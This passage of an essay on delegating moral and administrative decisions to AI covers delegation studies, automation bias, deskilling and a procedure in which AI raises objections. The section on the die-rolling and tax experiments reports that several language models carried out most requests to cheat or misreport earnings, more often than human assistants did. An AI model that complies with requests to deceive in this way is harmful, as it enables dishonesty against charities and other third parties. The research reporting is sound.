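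When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, people in the second study delegated more often to the AI and less often to a human. They also rated AI's moral ability slightly higher if they could delegate a real decision to it, perhaps to justify delegating. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI, though some may have cared less about the choice to begin with. Most people decided for themselves, but 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. If officials behave the same way, they will be most likely to delegate the hardest cases, which are the ones they could learn most from.

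### Dishonesty and the form of the instruction

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that whether people cheat when they delegate depends largely on how they instruct the machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

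| How the rolls were reported | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| By a machine following rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always six | About 50% |
| By a machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

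A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Someone who writes a rule to report a one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that people have a moral compass, "but delegation to AI makes it easier to ignore".

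Participants may also have taken the dial as a sign that the researchers allowed cheating, since they had provided a setting for it. Workplace software can give the same impression. A manager who would never tell a caseworker to ignore an applicant's explanation might happily select a setting called "prioritise inconsistencies". When ICE stopped its software from recommending release, nobody had to order the detention of a particular harmless man.

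About a quarter of participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for some cheating, and the share was not significantly higher when the assistant was a machine than when it was a person. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, while most human assistants refused, even though refusing cost them money.

In a similar experiment, participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, still more often than people did. Compliance fell most when an explicit ban on that form of cheating was added to the user's own instructions. Newer models may refuse more often. But an office that replaces a clerk with software may lose someone who would have objected to an improper instruction.

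### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong, even if they have no wish to avoid responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the software's design and how far people have to account for their decisions.

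Much of the evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine studies hired online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to take care. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. This fits the results from Virginia and Dane County, where judges often departed from the recommendations.

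Experts, too, can correct a harsh judgment less accurately when they are told a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair one if the researchers had labelled the score as AI-generated instead of human. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient. If caseworkers react the same way, a machine's unfair refusal would be harder to correct than a colleague's. But markers and caseworkers have different incentives, so the Home Office would need to test this on its own staff.

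### Whether people lose the skill

If moral understanding depends on practice, people who stop practising may lose it. Knutzen argues that too much deference leaves people with a poor mental map of moral questions, so they can explain less and cope badly with new cases. Pope Leo XIV made much the same argument about priests who let AI write their homilies. Lange thinks people will keep their expertise if they go on weighing a machine's answer against their own reasons. These predictions are plausible, but none of the three measured anyone's skill.

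Some direct evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancer. After their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study compared two periods and did not assign the AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

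The medical result makes a similar loss among judges more plausible, but spotting a growth is very different from judging what a burglar deserves, and we can only guess how large the loss would be or how soon it would appear. A loss of moral skill would also be harder to notice than a fall in the number of growths found. Practice doesn't guarantee skill, since most of the experienced bail judges in Angelova's study would have done better to follow the algorithm.

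The danger also differs between jobs. A judge who has sentenced people for 20 years could lose a skill. Many asylum caseworkers leave within a year, so those who start with AI summaries may never learn to follow an explanation through a 50-page transcript. A newly ordained priest who has always asked a chatbot what to say to the bereaved may have good things to say but not notice when a widow wants him to stop talking.

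Researchers could measure some of this. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts. Some got an AI assistant and training designed for it, some got the assistant with general training, and the rest got only the general training. Judges with the specific training were more likely to use the assistant. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so they could follow up by giving all the judges the same case without AI and comparing how well each group reasons. To test moral understanding as Hills describes it, they could then change one fact in the case and ask each judge whether the outcome should change, and why.

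### Using the machine to challenge a decision

A machine might instead improve a person's judgment by pointing out what he has missed. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from someone else's testimony if the exchange is cooperative. A caseworker who has to answer a good objection practises the abilities on Hills's list, even if it comes from software.

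The order matters. In two experiments with mock criminal cases, wrong advice from a supposed AI system made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgment. An asylum office could therefore use the following procedure:

1. The caseworker reads the transcript without a summary, then writes a provisional decision and his reasons. The software saves this version so that he cannot alter it.
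2. The machine receives the transcript and the draft. It lists the most serious objections to the draft, with page numbers, whether the draft grants or refuses the claim. It does not say what it would decide.
3. The caseworker checks each objection against the transcript and writes a short reply.
4. He makes the final decision and gives the reasons in his own words. The file keeps both versions and the objections.

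Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation influenced people about as much as one with good reasons, so the machine gives the caseworker only objections, not a verdict. Its instructions must also ask for objections rather than a justification.

Suppose the caseworker drafts a refusal that says the Ethiopian woman's only explanation for not mentioning her detention was that the official had asked her to be brief. The machine points to page 41, where she says she was afraid of the interpreter. The caseworker had read that page but forgotten it. He rereads it and decides that her silence counts for very little. If he had still disbelieved her, he would have had to write down why fear of the interpreter did not explain her silence, and her lawyer could have challenged that reason on appeal.

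This would take longer than deciding without a machine, and the Home Office introduced its summaries to save time. Caseworkers may also defend their own drafts out of pride, and a fluent machine can generate objections to a correct decision. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are wrong, and the objections lead caseworkers to correct 10 of them. The number of wrong decisions falls to 14 if they also abandon 4 of the 80 correct drafts, but rises to 22 if they abandon 12.

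An office could find out which happens by using the procedure for a random half of its cases and having experienced reviewers assess the decisions without knowing which half each case came from. For a prediction, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, the same test might show that the machine does better alone. Making a judge guess first would then gain little, and she could spend the time deciding how much risk justifies keeping the defendant in jail.
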